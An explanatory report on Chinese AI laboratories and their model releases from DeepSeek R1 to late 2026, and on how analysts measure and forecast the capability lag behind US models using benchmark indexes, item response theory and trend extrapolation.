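# Forecasting Chinese frontier AI progress and the reception of sudden model releases

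## The Chinese laboratories, their main releases and the terms used to compare models

A small group of Chinese companies trains large language models, programs that follow instructions in ordinary language to answer questions, write software or work through longer office tasks. The strongest models still come mostly from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers use "the frontier" to mean the most capable models publicly released at a given date. The best Chinese models trail it by some months, and governments, investors and researchers want to know whether that gap will shrink. Two releases surprised many of them: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

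### The laboratories

DeepSeek is a privately held affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund and took no outside money for years before 2026. *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, a Korean article from OhmyNews on Chinese companies and US chips, reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside round in June and about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in another in October. The internet company Tencent backed the October round, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

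Moonshot AI, a private Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors recently valued the company at about $50 billion and that it may list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Moonshot rents the computers it uses to train its models and prefers providers outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) explains why this preference has become a weakness.

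Two of the start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, are already listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, listed on 9 January 2026 at 165 Hong Kong dollars a share, according to the German investor article *MiniMax Aktie mit Kursexplosion* (2026).

The remaining laboratories belong to much larger businesses, which fund them. Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, employs the Qwen team and owns a chip designer, T-Head. Its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones and appliances, develops the MiMo models. Tencent, also listed, has its own series, called Hunyuan or Hy, as well as an interest in DeepSeek's success. ByteDance, the company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok, has long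 been privately held. It is strong in video generation and released the video model Seedance 2.5 in July 2026, as Liu (2026) reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*.

### The terms

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training is the process of adjusting them. The number of parameters measures only a model's size, but news reports often treat it as a measure of ability, as Mint did when it covered Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion, performs as well as models three or four times as large. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at any moment, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion at each step, which makes it far cheaper to run than its full size suggests.

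Training has two main stages. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities from vast amounts of text and takes a lot of computing power. Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work. Developers sometimes do part of post-training by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A reasoning model, which is largely a product of post-training, works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek built R1 in much the same way. DeepSeek gave an ordinary model, V3, many problems whose answers a computer could check, then reinforced the behaviour that led to correct answers. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes the procedure and says users immediately noticed that R1 displayed its whole chain of reasoning, while OpenAI showed only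 a summary.

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies charge developers per million tokens, with a higher price for output (the text a model generates) than for input (the text it receives). Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists R1 at $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much.

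These prices can be misleading, because some models write much more than others to reach the same answer, and companies may bill the reasoning as output too. Kimi K3's output price of $15 was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run with Kimi K3 ($2,437) than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($3,443). Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, while the median model used about 63 million.

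A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems or faults to repair in real software, with a rule for scoring them. Comparisons between models depend a good deal on who picks the benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of which were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model must rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. DeepSeek's own report, which used a different selection of benchmarks, had put the two models roughly level.

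Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one number. The most widely quoted is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. The firm revises the index from time to time, so scores are comparable only within the same version. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 in October 2026 to 47 in late November because Artificial Analysis had changed its method. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the later figure.

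An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download and run. Many people call such models "open source", although the developer may well keep the training data and code private. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model to customers, so the developer cannot charge much more than the cost of renting the chips. The weights often come out later than the model. A company may open its paid service on launch day and publish the weights some weeks later, or promise them without giving a date.

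Since 2022 companies have needed a US export licence to ship advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI processor, to China. For years Chinese developers could get round these controls by renting the same chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for rentals above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, on systems that use its Ascend chips.

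### The main releases

| Date | Model and developer | What came out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | General-purpose model with low running costs | Open |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Early reasoning model, available on DeepSeek's chat site | Closed |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | General-purpose model, later the base for R1 | Open |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1 | Open |
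| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | General-purpose model | Open |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot | Reasoning model; the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to CAISI | Open |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then | Open |
| By mid-July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | The top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Index until Kimi K3, according to Taboga | Open |
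| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion parameters; third on the same index | Open; Moonshot planned to publish them later that month |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | Kimi K3 with much more post-training | Open since early November |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | Kimi K3 with much more post-training | Open since early November |
| Early November 2026 | Hy4, Tencent | Model that reads images and operates software on screen | Open for the August preview; Tencent promised the final version's |
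| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, Alibaba | 2.4 trillion parameters, after a limited preview from 11 November | Closed |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4, Z.ai | Redesign of an existing model with 750 billion parameters | Unclear |
| 3 December 2026 | M4, MiniMax | 2.74 trillion parameters, adapted to run on Chinese chips | MiniMax said it would open them; no date at launch |

Some of these dates shift by a day with the time zone. For instance, the Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) dates Kimi K3 to 17 July.

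The last column varies more than the reputation of Chinese laboratories would suggest. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the closed release as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. But Alibaba had sold its largest models, the Max series, only as a paid service until August 2026, when it announced that it would open the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Three months later it released Qwen4-Max without open weights. It has kept opening the weights of smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December.

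The releases also differ in how much new training they involved, so counting them is an imprecise way to judge the pace of Chinese progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and GLM-5.4 likewise builds on an older model. Z.ai's next full-size model, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 and did not appear.

### Four things a release can show

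Headlines about China catching up tend to conflate four findings: a new model may be more capable than earlier ones, it may cost less, it may depend on different chips, or it may show that one more company can build a model as good as those others had already built.

Most people have higher capability in mind, and that finding depends heavily on the comparison. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at the time, yet CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and weaker than GPT-5 at software engineering and at breaking into computer systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a better claim to higher capability. When it appeared, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that no open-weight model had ever ranked so high relative to the frontier, though its weights were still two weeks from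 release.

Cost can mean what the developer spent on training, what it spends to run the model, or what it charges users. Outsiders can directly see only the price charged. A low price may reflect an efficient design or a company's willingness to give up profit to win customers. R1's price was public, but the small training budget that caused such a stir was mostly DeepSeek's own account, and analysts later questioned it. Independent testers can measure what a user pays to complete a task. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more. This advantage is much smaller than the 27-fold price difference of January 2025.

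The main question about a model's chips is whether the developer used them to train the model or only to run it. MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a chip from Alibaba's T-Head, and its technical report gives a speed of 1,589 tokens per second per Huawei chip. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, a report in Chinese state media, treats this as a sign that computing restrictions will not be decisive. But MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips, as the business daily 每日经济新闻 noted in *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), and the chip shortage affects large training runs most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on domestic chips. Chinese developers have taken early steps in that direction, though none yet amounts to a frontier model trained without Nvidia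 chips. Global Times says that Z.ai and DeepSeek have trained some models on Huawei hardware, and Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the Qwen team was training its next generation on T-Head chips, though he did not say on what scale.

Of the four, one more credible supplier can be the most painful for a company that sells models. Taboga reads Kimi K3 this way. The model came close to the frontier and was priced near frontier levels, so investors had little reason to think that AI would need fewer chips. But customers gained another supplier, which most threatened laboratories that sold models of similar quality and had no other large business. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell much further than Nvidia's. In his account, R1 had been mainly news about cost, and chipmakers suffered most from it.

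This distinction between R1 and Kimi K3 is not entirely clear-cut. R1 also made DeepSeek, which few people outside the field had heard of, a credible supplier of reasoning models only four months after OpenAI announced o1.

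## How the lag between Chinese and US models is measured

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the time between one company announcing a new kind of model and another coming close to matching it. By that measure, DeepSeek's R1 was four months behind OpenAI's o1. Most comparisons are harder because models have different strengths, and a new Chinese model rarely performs at exactly the same level as an older American one. Estimates of the lag for Chinese models released in 2026 range from just over one month to about eight, and much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts measure it.

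### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that people who talk about "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag. Anyone can estimate that lag from published scores because it concerns the past. The forward-looking lag is always a forecast because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

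The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead on some index and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's present level four months ago, so the backward-looking lag is four months. The follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level, so the forward-looking lag is six months. scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of about five months for Kimi K3, but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its April 2026 launch.

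Even the backward-looking lag is hard to calculate exactly, because laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps and usually no US model has exactly the follower's score. One solution is to use the two US frontier models that score just below and just above the follower. The lower-scoring model's release date gives the longest possible lag, since the US frontier had not yet reached the follower's level when that model came out. The higher-scoring model's release date gives the shortest. On one index, Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before it. K3 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the best single estimate of the lag is very close to 5.3 months.

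The other solution is to fit a trend line through each country's frontier models and measure the distance in time between the lines. For Kimi K3 on the same index, this gave 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they also show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the kind of curve the analyst fits, and a smooth line would be slow to show a real jump by a Chinese laboratory.

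Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has calculated the lag for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts back to the last day when the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. In data up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

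In a daily count like this, the lag grows by a day each day that no better Chinese model appears, and drops when one does. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 scored within a point of each other on Epoch's index. None passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag kept growing even though Chinese labs were releasing models steadily. Most estimates for Kimi K3 were made in the days after its launch, when a backward-looking lag is at its lowest. By mid-September, K3 had slipped from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

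### From benchmark results to a single score

All these calculations need a single scale for models from 2023 and 2026. Averages of benchmark results work poorly because old benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models. In CAISI's November 2025 test on OTIS-AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84%, compared with 92% for GPT-5 and 73% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Five months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored between 92% and 100%.

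CAISI deals with this through Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method from psychological testing. It treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions, and uses the simplest version of the method:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ without anyone labeling it as difficult.

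Under this formula the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales its scores so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. Each score has a margin of error of ±28 points, and if the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between about 11 and 18.

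Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 solves 50% of the time, and a 61% chance of solving one that V4 solves 10% of the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which is impossible if the weaker model solves the task more than 10% of the time.

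The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the same idea but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. It refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even when its own results have not changed. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of progress.

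The Artificial Analysis Index is simpler because it is a weighted average. The analyst scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index, and that the average does not account for how difficult or informative each benchmark is. However, scaling01 still considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness, which is what many customers want to know.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

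CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is the best-documented official measurement of the lag. The nine benchmarks fall into five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
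| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | IRT score | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

Two of the nine were held-out tests, whose tasks are not public, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one, PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, keeps the other, the ARC-AGI-2 set. The foundation calls it semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. It scored 16 and 17 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6 on the held-out tests, and 14 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult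 hacking challenges.

CAISI converted the scores into a lag by placing V4 on a chart of 35 models, fitted to 16 benchmarks, with a trend line for each country. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 had matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4, which means it has about three times V4's odds of solving a task.

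The two estimates differ by six months mainly because they use different benchmarks, and false scores have little to do with it. CAISI ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that its own set-up was not holding the model back. It also gave all models the same agent software and comparable token budgets.

Developers' own scores tend to be flattering, whatever country the developer comes from. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research programme SPAR, compared 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval roughly 3.5 to 6.6). The difference between US and Chinese laboratories was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so these data give no reason to distrust Chinese figures more than American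 ones. This shared bias has little effect on comparisons that use only developers' figures, but it has more when a Chinese developer's own score is compared with an independent score for a US model.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Outsiders cannot check results on private benchmarks. In a Hacker News thread started by enraged_camel, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a user called ollin offered two readings of the V4 results. One was that DeepSeek might have tuned its model to public benchmarks, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks. The less charitable one was that the US government had found US models to be best on benchmarks that only the US government can run. The second reading goes too far, because PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI alone controls. Ollin counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI has since described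 it as public, and the ARC Prize Foundation has no stake in a government ranking.

PortBench is still hard to interpret. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 42% on it, about the same as V4, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Yet Z.ai places GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. The PortBench results may reveal a real weakness that public benchmarks miss, or the test may reward something US models happen to be better at. Publishing the tasks would help settle the question, but it would also let developers train on them.

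A second objection concerns the choice and weighting of domains. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. V4's results included only one abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and its score there was one of its worst. V4 did well on all three mathematics benchmarks, but together they counted only as much as ARC-AGI-2. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably have put V4 closer to the frontier, and adding tests of writing or of languages other than English might have done so too.

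CAISI has also changed its mix of tests since it evaluated V4. In July, it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That lag is two months shorter than V4's, but some of the improvement may come from the new mix. The GLM-5.2 results include no abstract reasoning test, and CAISI had added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The choice of prompt also affected the mathematics scores, which were 5–10% lower without the Z.ai prompt that CAISI used.

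CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the V4 report, too, may have a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis Index shows it holding fairly steady.

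CAISI had already said in its V4 report that it committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out the crudest kind of manipulation, but the suite could still have been unbalanced from the start, since an agency can in good faith choose subjects that its own government cares about, such as hacking. Still, CAISI published results that favour V4, including its lower running costs, and Epoch, which has no government mandate, found a long-run average lag of seven months. Eight months is a believable figure for V4 if one accepts that hacking and abstract puzzles should count as much as mathematics.

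### Kimi K3 on different yardsticks

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared barely a day after Kimi K3's release. Until then, US officials and companies had been reassured by estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. Axios relied on rankings from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. One of these rankings covers front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. K3 had a rating of 1,679 there, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, so by this measure there was no lag. The Decoder compared these ratings with a result from Epoch AI on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert mathematics. K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

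Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. The selection favored K3 but did not put it first overall. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking, biology, the handling of very long documents or demanding pure mathematics.

The broad indexes fall between these extremes. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 points, 13 more than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, and behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, and Fable 5 came out 37 days before it, so the bracket on this index runs from 1.2 to 1.6 months. Trend lines on the same index gave a lag of 2.9 months.

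Epoch had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary, unofficial ECI of 155.5 from results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. That put the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. scaling01 had first predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relation between the two indexes. K3 had therefore done somewhat better on the tests in the Artificial Analysis Index than on the wider set used for the ECI.

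The ECI estimate is less precise than its narrow bracket suggests. The 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a width that corresponds to almost four months of frontier progress. The Chinese trend line eventually crosses the American one on the Artificial Analysis Index, but never on the ECI.

K3 looked considerably weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI a week after K3's release. The main exercise is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable US models did so six and seven times out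 of ten.

The other test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76%. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The US models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did not achieve it on any.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. The simulated network had no defenders. The two agencies did not convert K3's deficit into months, so it is not directly comparable with the brackets from the general indexes.

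The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was so uneven. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that had learned largely from Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of such work. But GLM-5.2 was relatively strong at hacking, which complicates the idea, at least as a general explanation for Chinese models. In CAISI's July evaluation, its hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old when GLM-5.2 was released, while its overall ability matched that of a six-month-old model.

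### Gaps in per cent

Some news reports give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, again the lowest on record.

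Percentage gaps are hard to convert into months. On a test with a maximum score, the last few points can take longer to gain than all the earlier ones, so the percentage gap may shrink while the lag in months does not. The choice of metric affects percentage gaps as much as it affects lags in months. SPAR found a US lead of 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on which of three metrics it used. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Index in late November, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gap of 28%, only weeks after China Daily's figure of 3%. The index's method had changed and US companies had released stronger models, so very little of the difference can come from Chinese models getting worse.

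### Chinese models and open-weight models

People also often confuse the lag of Chinese models behind US ones with the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best open-weight and closed models from any country on Epoch's index. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models covers a different group of models and a longer period, starting in 2023, so the difference between the two averages does not show that China has narrowed its lag by three months.

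Chinese models and open-weight models overlap. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, while the US frontier models were closed. But OpenAI has released open-weight models, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. If more Chinese companies withheld the weights of their best models, open-weight models could fall further behind while Chinese models as a whole kept pace.

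The open-closed figures also show that a gap in points may not match the gap in time. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two can differ because a backward-looking lag is counted from when the leader first passed the follower's level. A large jump by the leader after that date widens the gap in points without lengthening the lag.

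UK AISI separately estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents this as a general finding about Chinese models, naming GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and omits that it concerns only cyber tasks. The Decoder considered K3's results consistent with the same trend, in which the best open-weight models were improving at hacking but remained well behind closed ones.

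The index may also understate how far open-weight models lag, since Epoch AI cites some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. In a more recent comparison of only Chinese and US models, Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. This is close to Epoch's average since 2023.

### What the scores leave out

No capability index measures what it costs a developer to run a model. Artificial Analysis tracks the cost to users separately. In its tests, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but nearly three times as much as GLM-5.2 and more than 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that on a test of long office tasks, K3 came second to Fable 5 but cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. If two countries had equally capable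 models, the one that could afford to run many more copies would have an advantage. scaling01 considers this one reason the usual estimates understate the US lead.

The scores also do not adjust for model size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2.6, so part of its improvement may come from its size rather than from better methods. US companies do not publish the size of their models, but scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the software company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. If this loose inference is right, K3 reached a similar score with nearly twice as many parameters.

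Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and a comparison of release dates leaves out that time. scaling01 suspects that US laboratories also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about another month. Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders cannot date them.

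Even a launched model can leave the lag unchanged if it is strong enough. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161, well above K3's. Including it did not change K3's bracket, which depends only on the two US models nearest to K3. A US laboratory could therefore suddenly double its lead in ability without changing the backward-looking lag.

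## What forecasts of Chinese progress are built from

Forecasters can estimate how long Chinese laboratories will need to reach a given level by extending past benchmark scores, or by judging where the inputs behind those scores, such as chips, money and skilled researchers, are heading. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, takes the second approach. It compares the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and computing power. Because China did not clearly lead on any of these, Recorded Future thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030, though it also thought Chinese models were only three to six months behind and gaining.

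### Extending past scores

An extrapolation starts from observed release dates and scores. The forecaster chooses which models to fit a line through and assumes the line will continue. In July 2026 scaling01 tried several such extrapolations.

| Trend lines used | Index | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| All leading Chinese models | ECI | They match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch |
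| Moonshot alone | ECI | It matches Mythos Preview in December 2026, after 8.6 months |
| Z.ai alone | ECI | It matches Mythos Preview in December 2026, after 8.8 months |
| Chinese against US models | ECI | Chinese models never catch up |
| Chinese against US models | Artificial Analysis | Chinese models move ahead in late 2027 |
| Moonshot against Anthropic | Artificial Analysis | Moonshot moves ahead in February 2027 |

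On the ECI, using Moonshot's line instead of the national line makes the crossing date more than two months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis Index, the crossing moves from late 2027 to February, but the American side of that comparison also changes.

Tracking each laboratory separately can reveal a fast company that a combined trend may miss, and the best Chinese model of 2027 will come from whichever company is ahead by then. But a forecaster who looks at the results first and then extends the steepest line tends to overstate progress. Suppose four laboratories all improve by 12 points a year, but each has released so few models that the estimates of their speed have a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the four estimates will on average be about 15 points a year, which is 3 points too high. Over two years the error adds up to 6 points, or about five months of recent frontier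 progress.

scaling01 admits to some of this bias, having singled out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, whose risky bets had paid off. A fairer method would be to simulate many possible futures for every laboratory and take the best model in each, without deciding in advance whose it will be.

The target can also be uncertain. scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview's ECI has a 90% confidence interval from 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, crossing that interval takes nearly seven months. The published range for the national forecast, 8.7 to 14.4 months, is too narrow because it leaves out this uncertainty. The estimated score also has a large effect on the American trend, with Anthropic gaining 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is included and 18.1 if it is not.

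An extrapolation will be too low if a new method speeds up Chinese labs, and too high if they run short of something they have relied on, most likely chips.

### How much computing power China has

Chinese researchers themselves have been gloomy about computing power. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said there that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He added that Chinese companies already used most of their computing power to serve customers, which left little for research.

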